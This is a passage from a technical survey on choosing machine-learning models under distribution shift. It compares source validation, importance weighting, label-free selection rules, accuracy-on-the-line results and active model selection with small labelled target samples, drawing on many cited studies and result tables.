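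However, the argument for DEV has a gap. Covariate shift in the images does not imply covariate shift in the features, because a network discards information when it computes them. Suppose predictor A from the roadside example computes features that have the same distribution by day and at night but predict the number of cars less accurately at night. The small classifier can't tell source from target, so every weight is 1 and A's DEV score is its source risk, 1.8, instead of its target risk, 6.6. Each candidate also has its own features and therefore its own weights, so the errors in two candidates' scores can be quite different.

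### Confidence, clusters and agreement with an ensemble

Other rules use no source labels and score a candidate only by how it behaves on the unlabelled target. The simplest measures the entropy of the candidate's predictions, which is low when they are confident. BNM and InfoMax also reward a candidate for predicting many classes. Cluster-based rules group the target images by their features. One of them, the V-measure, scores how well these groups match the candidate's predicted classes.

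These rules can give high scores to inaccurate networks. For example, a network that puts every image in the same class with complete confidence gets the best possible entropy score. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out a similar weakness in soft neighbourhood density, a rule that gives a network a higher score when target images have many close neighbours. This rule works only if the network has not collapsed all the target images into one cluster.

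EnsV averages the predictions of all candidates on each target image, treats the ensemble's answer as the label, and selects the candidate that agrees with these labels most often. *Simplifying and Stabilizing Model Selection in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced EnsV, emphasises that the ensemble is guaranteed to do better than the worst candidate. For convex losses, this follows because the ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of the candidates under any shift.

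The guarantee applies to the ensemble, but EnsV deploys only one candidate. Suppose three of five candidates learned the same shortcut and give identical answers that are right 60% of the time, while the other two are right 90% of the time. If each candidate has one vote, the three always determine the ensemble's answer, so EnsV selects one of them. EnsV therefore works best when most candidates are reasonably good and make different errors.

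### Re-tests by other researchers

New selection rules usually do well in the papers that propose them, but independent comparisons have been less favourable. Musgrave and colleagues (2021) examined the published code of adaptation methods and re-ran the methods under common conditions. According to the summary of that work in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023), many earlier studies had selected their models on target labels, and the choice of selection rule changed the results more than the choice of adaptation algorithm did.

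Ericsson and colleagues then ran their own comparison of fifteen rules on 21 shifts between image datasets. For each shift, they trained ten configurations of each of six adaptation algorithms and saved 20 checkpoints per configuration, which gave 200 candidates per algorithm. For some of the rules, the table shows the average target accuracy of the selected candidates and the rank correlation between the rule's scores and target accuracy.

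| Rule | Target accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| Source validation | 65.6% | 0.50 |
| InfoMax | 64.5% | 0.36 |
| Entropy | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | −0.15 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index (compact, well-separated clusters) | 25.9% | −0.60 |
| Oracle selection | 69.9% | – |

Only two of the fourteen other rules, the V-measure and the closely related adjusted mutual information, beat source validation on average. They led by 0.7 points, about a sixth of the gap between source validation and oracle selection. Each did better than source validation for four of the six algorithms, but was more than three points worse for one of the other two.

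Ericsson and colleagues also trained networks on the source alone and selected one by source validation. It reached 63.5% on the target. Nine of the fourteen rules averaged less than this, so users of those rules would have done better to skip adaptation. Some rules work better on target images that the adaptation has not used, and Ericsson and colleagues recommend setting some target images aside for selection.

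The failures were worse when the source data were unavailable and the user could only adapt an existing network to the target. Ericsson and colleagues tested this on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, so random guessing is right 1.5% of the time. They included the unadapted network, which was 56.5% accurate, in the pool as a safe choice. With one adaptation algorithm, the entropy rule still selected networks that averaged 4.8% accuracy, and another rule, the adjusted Rand index, selected networks that averaged 1.6%. Selection by the V-measure averaged 61.3% over three algorithms, better than no adaptation, and oracle selection averaged 64.9%.

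In another experiment on Office-Home, the network adapted to each small batch of target images as it arrived. Every rule averaged at least 19 points below the unadapted network, which was also in the pool. Even oracle selection beat the unadapted network by less than two points, so adaptation could help only slightly.

How well source validation ranks candidates also depends on the adaptation algorithm. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) reports the weighted rank correlation between each rule's scores and target accuracy, separately for each algorithm. For the BSP algorithm, source validation averaged 0.87 over 18 shifts, with a low of 0.64, while versions of the BNM rule averaged about 0.4. When BSP networks were scored on source images they had trained on instead of held-out ones, the correlation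 was only 0.49.

### DEV and EnsV in a larger pool

Ericsson and colleagues left DEV out of their comparison. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues tested both DEV and EnsV in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), using DomainNet126, a set of images in 126 classes and four styles. Each of the twelve shifts goes from one style to another, such as from clip art to photographs. Each shift had 200 candidates, 20 checkpoints from each of ten adaptation algorithms. The measure is regret, which is how many points the selected candidate's target accuracy falls below the best candidate's.

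| Rule | Average regret | Worst regret | Shifts on which it beat source validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 2.4 | 4.7 | – |
| DEV | 17.5 | 49.3 | 1 of 12 |
| Entropy | 4.4 | 9.1 | 2 of 12 |
| BNM | 4.9 | 8.5 | 1 of 12 |
| EnsV | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8 of 12 |
| Consensus rule of Kay and colleagues | 1.1 | 4.8 | 8 of 12 |

DEV lost more than ten points on half of the shifts, although it had been nearly perfect in the tests by You et al. A likely reason is the size and variety of the pool. You et al. chose among a few dozen configurations of a single algorithm, whose features are probably alike. The pool in Kay et al. mixes ten algorithms, so the errors in the weights differ more between candidates, and the lowest of 200 noisy scores is more likely to belong to a bad candidate whose score is low by chance.

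EnsV did slightly better than source validation on average and had a similar worst case. The consensus rule of Kay and colleagues also compares each candidate with the ensemble, but class by class. It estimates how often a candidate confuses one class with another, mixes this estimate with a cautious default, and calculates each candidate's probability of being the best. Their method is mainly for deciding which target images to label, and the rule in the table is its starting point, before any images are labelled. They report that this rule matched or beat the best earlier label-free rules on 20 of 26 tasks.

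EnsV's largest gain came on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs in the WILDS collection of real-world shifts. Source validation had a regret of 9.8 points there, compared with 6.1 for the consensus rule and 0.9 for EnsV. That comparison favours the label-free rules, because Kay and colleagues included only WILDS tasks where selection with the standard validation set lost more than one point. On the twelve DomainNet126 shifts, which they did not filter this way, EnsV's average gain over source validation was 0.4 points.

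### When every candidate looks perfect on the source

Source validation cannot rank the candidates if they all get the same score. This happens in tests of compositional generalization, where a network must recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, it might see yellow apples and green bananas in training and then have to recognise a green apple.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets of images with known attributes such as shape, size and colour. They varied how many attributes a test image could share with the most similar training image. When test images had the same combinations as the training images, almost every network was perfectly accurate. In most cases, accuracy fell as the number of shared attributes decreased. No network did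 well on attribute values that never appeared in training.

Camposampiero and colleagues selected networks by accuracy on a random tenth of the training data. Nearly all candidates are perfect on such data, so the scores can hardly separate a network that has learned shape and colour independently from one that has memorised which pairs go together. They also tried selection measures designed for new combinations, but these did no better. It is therefore not straightforward to find a rule that separates the candidates using only the source, even when the researcher knows exactly what kind of shift to expect.

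### Validating on other shifted data

A user may have labelled data from shifts other than the one in the target. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, measured how much such data help. They trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Each candidate was trained with one or more of five methods meant to make a network more robust, at various strengths.

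Hanselle and colleagues treated each group of corruptions in turn as the target and selected a candidate in three ways: on clean images, on images with corruptions from the other three groups, and on held-out images from the target group itself, which is oracle selection. The table shows the average error on the target group. Plain training had an error of 25.1%.

| Validation images | Best single method | Combinations of methods |
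|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Corruptions from the other groups | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Corruptions from the target group (oracle selection) | 14.0% | 12.2% |

Validating on other corruptions closed 74% of the gap between clean validation and oracle selection for single methods, and 78% for combinations. Clean images were a particularly poor guide to which method to use. Adversarial training, which trains on images slightly altered to maximize the loss, had an error of 19.5% on the corruptions even with its strength tuned on clean images, but clean validation generally selected other methods.

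In DomainBed, by contrast, validating on held-out environments was no better than ordinary source validation. One difference is that DomainBed's source already contains several environments, so its ordinary validation set includes some shift, whereas clean CIFAR-10 images include none. Holding out a DomainBed environment also removes training data, while the corrupted images were used only for validation. Corruption doesn't change an image's label, so the relation between image and label in the validation set never conflicts with the one in the target, as it does in Colored MNIST.

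Corrupted images are also unusually easy to obtain, because software can produce them from images that already have labels. Hanselle and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on their other main dataset, which records which of two chatbot replies people preferred. They trained on judgements about helpfulness and tested on judgements about harmlessness, so they had no other shifted environment to validate on. Selecting a combination of methods using helpfulness data gave an error of 47.4% on the harmlessness data, barely better than chance, while selecting one using labelled harmlessness data gave 32.1%.

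## Comparisons of many trained models: does the ranking carry over to the target?

Source validation can pick a good candidate without estimating its target risk correctly, as long as the candidates rank in roughly the same order on the target. Researchers with labels from both distributions can check this by scoring hundreds of trained models on held-out source data and on target data, then plotting one score against the other. If the points lie close to a rising line, the best model on the source is also close to the best on the target, even if all the models lose a lot of accuracy. If the points form a cloud, the source score is little help, and if the line falls, source validation picks some of the worst candidates.

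### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made such plots for more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They used the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Raw accuracies cannot follow a straight line for long because they stop at 100%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

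| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
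| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained networks | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line but not off it.

An R² near 1 is easier to reach when the pool includes very poor models, but users usually choose among fairly good ones. Suppose R² is 0.99 for the whole pool and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. On a shortlist with a tenth of the pool's spread in source scores, R² is only about 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the model that scores higher on the source also scores higher on the target for about 75% of shortlisted pairs, compared with 97% of pairs from the whole pool. Choosing the worse shortlisted model usually does little harm, because the shortlisted models also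 differ little on the target.

### Why there might be a line

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict a line, since it allows target error to fall anywhere within a wide band. Miller and colleagues therefore offer a simple model. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the d input variables are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

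Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but it is small when d is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, source accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% become target accuracies of about 72%, 81.5% and 87.5%. Every model is less accurate on the target, but the ranking stays the same. If β = 0.5 and σ = 1, then with 95% probability the last term changes the 81.5% by at most about 0.1 percentage points when d is 100,000 and by up to nearly 4 when d is 100.

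This derivation assumes that the noise keeps the same shape and that the models contain no information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues found exceptions that correspond to both assumptions. Adding noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. Pre-training on other data can give a model information about the shift, and on the wildlife camera data the pre-trained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. In a pool that mixes two lines, a model on the lower line can have the best source score but not the best target score.

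Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, was the worst case. Networks with about 95% accuracy on the source had target accuracies from 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble one another. Imitating this with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 increased the variation, mainly because the test set then had fewer independent cases.

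A user may also care about a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests this worst-group accuracy under shifts in how labels relate to where the data came from. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the source was not strongly correlated with that on the target.

### When source and target accuracy move in opposite directions

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced negative correlations between source and target accuracy by combining wrong training labels with a shortcut feature. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

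| Training labels | Networks | Relation of source to target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| correct | fit every training label | positive |
| half corrupted | fit every training label | negative |
| half corrupted | stopped or restrained before fitting every label | positive but weaker |

Results were similar on Colored MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of coloured digits. Among networks that fitted every training label, the correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

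A likely mechanism is that a network can fit a wrong label only by relying on peculiarities of the mislabelled image, since the relevant features point to the right label. Memorising wrong labels therefore puts weight on irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on the source, but a shift can move many irrelevant features at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier puts a weight of 1 on each of 100 irrelevant features, and the shift moves each one against the classifier by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The total score then falls by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If no correctly classified case scored above 20 before the shift, the theorem guarantees that at least 98.9% of these cases become errors. With 50 irrelevant features, the guarantee is only 22%.

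Adding training data does not fix this, because a larger training set also contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear simulations with label noise, adding data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. For the satellite images, stopping training early restored a positive relation between source and target accuracy.

### Subsets in which the line reverses

The line can rise for the whole target but fall for a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for such parts as follows.

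1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source and record which target cases each one classifies correctly.
2. Choose a subset size and give every target case a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected cases with models that played no part in the search.

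The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Target | Cases | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
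| Terra Incognita wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all cases and −0.60 on the selected 55,000. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the cases that models got wrong most often.

Without step 4, the result would not be evidence, because a search through thousands of cases could probably find some on which a given set of models happens to show a negative correlation. The correlation also stayed negative, though weaker, when the search used some families of networks and the test used others. So the subsets reflect something that models trained on the same source have in common.

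The cause of the falling lines is less certain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations, shortcuts that work on the source but not on the target. Wrong labels in the target could have the same effect, because a better model more often gives the true answer to a mislabelled case, which is then counted as an error. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified cases does not rule this out, since cases that almost every model misses cannot separate good models from bad ones. It is also unclear what the selected cases have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a condition from the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all patients.

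A correlation also does not show how many points of accuracy separate the models. Suppose model P is right on 80% of the selected 77% of cases and 60% of the rest, while model Q is right on 78% and 80%. Q is worse on the selected cases, but its overall accuracy is 78.5%, against 75.4% for P. Choosing Q by source validation therefore gives the better model for this target, but the worse one for a clinic whose patients all resemble the selected cases. The clinic could not learn this in advance from the search, which needs target labels.

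### Conditional shift in census and traffic data

Most of the high R² values above come from image data, where the right label for a picture rarely depends on where someone took it. Tables of personal or traffic data often lack variables that affect the outcome, so the relation between inputs and outcome can change from place to place. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 86,000 model configurations on five such datasets. They used Cai and colleagues' decomposition to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy came from conditional shift. The table shows seven pairs they picked to represent different kinds of shift.

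| Prediction | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
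| Severity of road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

R² was at least 0.75 in the two pairs where covariate shift dominated and at most 0.51 in the five others. A model with a higher source score has usually learned the source's relation between inputs and outcome in more detail, and under conditional shift some of that detail is wrong for the target. Among those five pairs, the size of the conditional share is a poor guide to R², since the taxi data have both the largest share and the highest R². The ranking can also change under covariate shift, as it does for A and B in the roadside example.

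The failure was common in these datasets. Conditional shift accounted for most of the drop in at least 80% of the 169 source–target pairs that lost more than eight points. Liu and colleagues suspected that knowledge of English affects income differently in California and Puerto Rico, and adding that variable cut the drop from about 10 points to about 2. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

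### Source validation as the training set grows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) tested whether the ranking depends on the amount of training data. They used eight prediction tasks, including delivery times, bank fraud and flight delays, with training sets from 10,000 to about ten million cases. In most tasks the target is a later period. For flights, the training data run from 2016 to 2022 and the test data come from 2024. At every training size they tuned each method either on held-out source cases or on cases that resemble the target, which for flights came from 2023.

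At small sample sizes, the choice of validation set usually made little difference to target performance, but from roughly a million cases onwards it mattered on several tasks. Neural networks tuned on source data kept improving on the source while getting worse on the target, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Networks tuned on target-like data generally improved or levelled off. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, was less sensitive to the choice of validation set, with smaller gains or mild losses under source validation.

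A sweep of 95,700 networks suggests why. On source test data, larger networks did better on almost every task, and their advantage grew with the size of the training set. On the target, networks with about 100,000 parameters did as well as much larger ones on most tasks. So as training data grows, source validation increasingly favours large networks whose extra capacity usually doesn't help on the target. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrong labels and more data, though the cause may be different.

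In many applications a user can apply the remedy by holding out the latest period for validation, but the training data then lack the most recent cases. A foundation model for tables can use these cases in another way, because it reads labelled cases as part of its input instead of being tuned on them. Rubachev and colleagues compared the two uses on three tasks with a deliberately increased shift. Adding target-like cases to the input of one such model, TabPFN v3.5, improved its predictions, but they still got worse as the number of source cases grew. A neural network that used the same cases only for selection was more stable, and selecting with 5,000 of them worked about as well as with 40,000.

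### Small losses within a search, larger ones between model families

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline lesions. They made all their choices by source validation and then checked how much test performance this had lost. They scored models by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. In five of six searches over settings, the configuration that scored best on source validation was not the best on at least one test set.

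One of the five was a search for the learning rate of DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on 142 million unlabelled photographs. The researchers adapted it to outline polyps. The three target collections were ColonDB, ETIS and CVC-T.

| Learning rate | Source validation | ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
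| 0.001 (selected) | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

The selected rate loses 0.009 on ColonDB, less than the 0.013 by which two identical runs can differ, and it has the best average. Tuning on ColonDB alone would have selected a rate of 0.003, which loses 0.118 on ETIS. Also, when there are several test sets and the configurations are close, the selected one can easily fail to be the best on at least one test set, so five out of six is weak evidence against source validation. In a similar search on skin lesions, the average loss was 0.002.

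Source validation did much worse at choosing between different kinds of model. For breast ultrasound, a residual U-Net trained from scratch scored 0.824 on source validation, against 0.803 for the adapted DINOv2. On images from two other institutions, the U-Net scored 0.646 and 0.598, and DINOv2 scored 0.713 and 0.705. Choosing by source score would therefore have lowered the target scores by 0.067 and 0.107. The validation set had only 54 images, so the source ranking is uncertain, but DINOv2 was ahead on all eight target sets in the study, including the polyp and skin sets. As with the wildlife cameras, pre-trained networks and networks trained from scratch seem to follow different lines relating source and target scores.

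### Predicting target accuracy without labels

Scatter plots of target accuracy need target labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well ten methods can rank models by target accuracy when the methods use only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The benchmark has 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. Earlier papers often calculated the correlation between a method's scores and target accuracy within a single network architecture, and got values above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, as a user choosing among published models would.

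Two of the better methods estimate target accuracy without target labels. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. Its estimate of target accuracy is the share of target cases above the same threshold. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy often gives nearly the same line as plotting the agreement rates of pairs of models. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a user can estimate the line from it. In its simplest form, the agreement method uses this one rising line to convert each model's source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy. It can then predict how far accuracy will fall, but it ranks the models exactly as source validation does.

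| Target | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Blond men in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Women with an illness in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 |

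Yu and colleagues measure the rank correlation between predicted and true target accuracy, and call a method effective on a dataset when the correlation exceeds 0.7. Thresholded confidence is effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. The main comparison leaves out plain source accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether either method would choose models better than source validation does. Oracle selection gained several points on Terra Incognita in DomainBed, so better selection could help there, but none of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.44 on that dataset.

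The three datasets whose target is a disadvantaged subgroup were especially hard. On each, at most one of the ten methods was effective, and many had negative correlations. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond, and methods that rely on confidence count these errors as correct answers. Small size alone does not make a subgroup hard. When the researchers tested each class of PACS separately, the average correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79.

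*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are unreliable because they use evidence only from the model they evaluate, and it adds signals from a separate foundation model. These signals can expose a confident error only if the foundation model does not rely on the same shortcut as the evaluated model. *STAMP* (2026) uses no target inputs. It ranks models by their behaviour on pairs of source images, and was tested on 71 models and nine benchmarks. Like source validation, it can reflect only shifts that the source images or their pairing imitate.

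## Experiments that use a small labelled sample from the target

When no label-free method ranks the candidates reliably, as on the Terra Incognita cameras, a user can still label a few target cases. Suppose the user counts the cars by hand in ten images from the new road, where the true gap between A and B is 3.75. With the scatter assumed earlier, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1.8, so the user picks A by mistake about 2% of the time. About 24 hand-counted images estimate the gap as precisely as 200 weighted source images, and the estimate from the hand-counted images remains valid under conditional shift.

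One could instead use the same labels to learn the weights of an ensemble, or to check whether a new predictor beats a safe default. Reusing a label for a second purpose gives a biased answer, so a small sample has to be divided between these uses.

### How few labels are enough to choose

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, studied predictors that need a small correction for the target. They fitted several corrections, each suited to a different kind of shift, and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate labelled target sample. They prove that choosing among L candidates with n labels adds excess risk of order √(log L/n), so the number of candidates matters only through its logarithm.

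The real data include light spectra from which a model predicts the moisture of corn or the dry matter of mangoes. The target data come from another spectrometer, another variety of mango or another stage of ripeness. The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over ten random splits.

| Target | Labels to fit / to choose | Regression on source | Regression on fitting labels only | Selected correction |
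|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, spectrometer mp6 | 24 / 12 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Corn, spectrometer mp5 | 24 / 12 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Mango, variety Caly | 60 / 120 | 1.208 | 0.652 | 0.642 |
| Mango, variety KP | 60 / 120 | 2.011 | 1.551 | 1.398 |
| Mango, ripe | 60 / 120 | 1.821 | 2.062 | 1.505 |
| Mango, unripe | 60 / 120 | 1.908 | 1.188 | 1.091 |

In four of the six tasks, the selected correction had a lower average error than any single correction used every time. In the other two, it was worse than the best single correction by 0.004 (corn) and 0.023 (mango), so twelve labels were enough for a reasonable choice on corn. The mango comparison with the target-only regression somewhat favours selection, because the selected correction used 180 target labels and the regression used 60.

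When classifiers are judged by accuracy, many labels don't help to rank them, because a case on which all candidates agree cannot change their order. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on 10% of target images, and the better one is right on 60% of those. To pick the better one with 95% probability, the user needs to label about 65 images on which they disagree, or about 670 images chosen at random.

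*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that labelling only the cases where classifiers disagree is not enough to choose between them when confidence matters too. In selective prediction, a classifier answers the cases it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person, so errors made with high confidence count for more. If two classifiers give the same answers, but one is surer of the first image and the other of the second, the labels of those two images can decide between them. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy but none by a measure of selective prediction. To guarantee the winner by that measure, whatever the remaining labels turned out to be, took labels for 56–57% of the cases on average. A user who accepts a small risk of a wrong choice can stop much earlier.

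### Picking the cases to label

Active model selection uses the candidates' predictions to choose which cases a person should label next. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) first give every candidate the same probability of being the best, and assume that the best one is wrong with probability ε. After each label, they multiply the probability of every candidate that was right by (1 − ε)/ε and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. They then choose the case whose label they expect to most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

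With ε = 0.1 the factor is 9, so a lead of three correct answers makes a candidate 729 times as probable as its rival. With ε = 0.4 the same lead makes it only 3.4 times as probable. Okanovic and colleagues found that setting ε above the best model's actual error rate often works better, because it keeps a few early labels from determining the choice. On 18 collections of classifiers, their method, ModelSelector, needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model, and up to 72% fewer to find one within a percentage point of its accuracy. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) extends the approach to language models with a method called Select-LLM.

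ModelSelector treats the candidates as equally good at the start and learns one overall score for each. Kay and colleagues use more of the information in the predictions. Their method, CODA, takes its starting estimates of each candidate's errors by class, and of its probability of being the best, from the label-free consensus rule described earlier. It then adds labels:

1. For every unlabelled case, work out how those probabilities would change under each possible label, and average the results according to how likely each label is. Ask a person to label the case with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.
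2. Update the error estimates for the class that the person named, recalculate the probabilities, and return to step 1.

If a candidate mistakes a fox for a dog, CODA lowers its estimate of that candidate's accuracy on foxes in general. Kay and colleagues compared CODA on 26 tasks with five other ways to use labels. The table shows each method's average regret over all tasks, in points of accuracy. The last column counts the tasks on which each method had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels.

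| Method | Cases it labels | Regret after 50 labels | Regret after 100 labels | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | any | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Uncertainty sampling | those with the most uncertain average prediction | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Active Testing | those where candidates probably have a high loss | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| VMA | those that best separate pairs of candidates | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
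| ModelSelector | those that reveal most about the best candidate | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3 |
| CODA | the same, using errors by class | 0.7 | 2.7 | 18 |

CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to come within a point of the best candidate on more than half of the tasks, and fewer than 100 on more than 80% of them. Kay and colleagues report that it needed over 70% fewer labels than ModelSelector, the previous state of the art.

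The source of CODA's advantage differs between tasks. On ten collections of published image and text classifiers, its average regret fell from 3.9 points before any label to 0.1 after 50. On the twelve DomainNet126 shifts, its regret was 1.1 both before any label and after 50, then 0.6 after 100, so its early lead there came almost entirely from the consensus. Random sampling on these shifts had a regret of 2.0 after 50 labels, only slightly better than the 2.4 for source validation, which uses no target labels.

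CODA's poor average after 100 labels comes from one task, CoLA, which is to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. CODA's regret on CoLA was 0.4 after 50 labels, but around the 70th label it switched to a classifier that gives the same answer for every sentence, and after 100 labels its regret was 56 points. Without CoLA, its average regret after 100 labels would be 0.5. Most of the sentences belong to one class, and the cautious default in CODA's estimates made the classes look more balanced than they were. The labelled cases are not a random sample, so a user could not directly estimate the chosen classifier's target accuracy from them. A separate set of randomly chosen labels would expose a failure this large.

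Training and choosing a predictor compete for the same labels. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled and many unlabelled images. Choosing a program by the agents' own feedback score reduced performance by up to 47% compared with the best program available. Where label-free scores failed, using labels to choose a program could help more than using them for training. The experiments had few labels but no deliberate distribution shift.

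### Should the weights vary by region?

A user can also learn to combine the candidates instead of choosing one. Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, used labelled target data to fit a linear model to the outputs and internal features of several networks. In their simulation, with 3,000 target cases for fitting, the combined model's error was 89% lower than the best single network's when the source and target networks saw different inputs, but only 9% lower when both saw all the inputs. On paintings from DomainNet, combining raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.6%. A few hundred labels support far fewer weights than this, so the choice of which weights to learn matters.

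In the roadside example with uncorrelated errors, the best single set of weights gives a target risk of 1.99, while separate weights for day and night would give 1.79. However, the user has to estimate both sets of weights, and with few labels the noise in those estimates can increase the risk by more than the 0.20 gained.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, tried to predict from a small sample whether such regional weights would pay. They trained five regression models on source data (boosted trees, a random forest, ridge regression, a neural network and nearest neighbours) and froze them. They then drew 512 labelled target cases and split them into 205 for diagnosis, 215 for fitting combinations and 92 for a final check. The diagnosis works as follows:

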